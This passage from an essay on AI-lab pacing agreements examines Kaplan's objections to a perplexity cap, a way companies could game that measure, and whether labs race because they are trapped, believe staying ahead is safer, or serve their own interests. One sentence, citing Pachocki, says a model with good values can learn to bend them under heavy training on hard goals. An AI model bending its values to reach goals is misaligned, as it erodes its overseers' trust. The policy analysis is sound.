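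Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

A company could cheat by halving the probability its model gives to every word and spreading the other half evenly over the whole vocabulary. A model with a perplexity of 2 would then score nearly 4, although it would still rank the possible next words in the same order. An inspector with access to the model itself should catch this.

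Reinforcement learning is a harder problem because a company that had reached the limit could use it to keep improving its model without cheating. It can make a model much better at finishing tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Pachocki wrote in his own essay that a model with generally good values can learn to bend them if it gets enough training on very hard goals. A limit on perplexity alone might therefore encourage the kind of training that worries him.

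Kaplan's objections are correct, even though a company that wanted no limits could make the same ones. In the game, a measure that companies can get around lowers d, the chance of catching a breach, and a pact with a fine of 2 fails once d drops below one half. Inspectors would probably need several measures, including tests of what the finished model can do and records of how much computing went into each stage of training.

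### Trapped, better in front, or protecting themselves

The most charitable explanation is that the companies mean what they say but competition keeps them from slowing down. The State of AI reported a comment from Coxon that partly supports this. He said the safety work at Anthropic was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. But competition only explains why a company acting for its own sake would keep racing. If managers share Hubinger's estimate and care about everyone AI might kill, a few points of market share should not be enough to keep them racing. They would also need a reason to think that slowing down on their own would do no good.

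These companies usually argue that a careful company does more good by staying in front. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that Anthropic dropped its old promise to pause in the same month it raised $30 billion, and cites Kaplan's explanation in *Time* that a promise binding only Anthropic had stopped being sensible while its rivals were "blazing ahead". The newsletter Memorandum calls this logic coherent, but observes that every participant in every arms race has used it.

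Whether the argument works depends on quantities that nobody has measured. Racing by the careful company lowers the overall risk if

Δ × (R − r) > a

where Δ is how much racing raises the chance that the careful company leads, R is the risk of catastrophe if a careless company leads, r is the risk if the careful one does, and a is the risk that racing adds by speeding up everyone. Suppose racing raises the careful company's chance of leading from 20% to 60%, and that its leadership means a 6% risk where a careless leader would mean 10%. Racing then removes 1.6 percentage points of risk and is justified only if the extra speed adds less than that. Any company that thinks itself more careful than its rivals can do this sum and decide to race, and most of them probably do think so.

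A less flattering explanation is that calls for pacing improve a company's reputation or help it shape the rules. Axios quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accusing OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Bores is a prominent critic of the industry, and a company may have good reasons to oppose a particular bill. But outside auditors are among the enforcers that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked for in his essay. If OpenAI's lobbyists opposed such audits, we can infer little about the company's policy from his essay, even if he was sincere.

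Self-interest explains the companies' endorsements better than it explains what the employees did. Coxon gave up shares, and the anonymous signatories could hardly have been seeking credit. A company can easily employ people who fear the race while lobbying for rules that serve its own interests.

Companies' responses to a bill with a binding audit requirement would help to tell the explanations apart. A company trapped in the race should welcome mandatory audits that apply to all its rivals, because they would work like the fine in the game. A company that is mainly protecting its reputation would praise the bill's aim and then try to remove the requirement. Drafts and lobbying records would show which a company had done, provided they covered what it said in private.

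The argument for staying in front can be tested by what a company does with a clear lead. It should use some of that lead for safety, for instance by testing for longer or giving safety research a larger share of its computers. If it uses the whole lead to get further ahead, being in front has not led to the extra care that was supposed to justify the race.

The companies' private forecasts could be the most revealing evidence. Before a launch, managers presumably estimate what a delay of three or six months would cost. If they expected to lose most of their customers to competitors, they really couldn't slow down alone, but if they expected to lose a few per cent of a year's revenue, they could have afforded to and chose not to.
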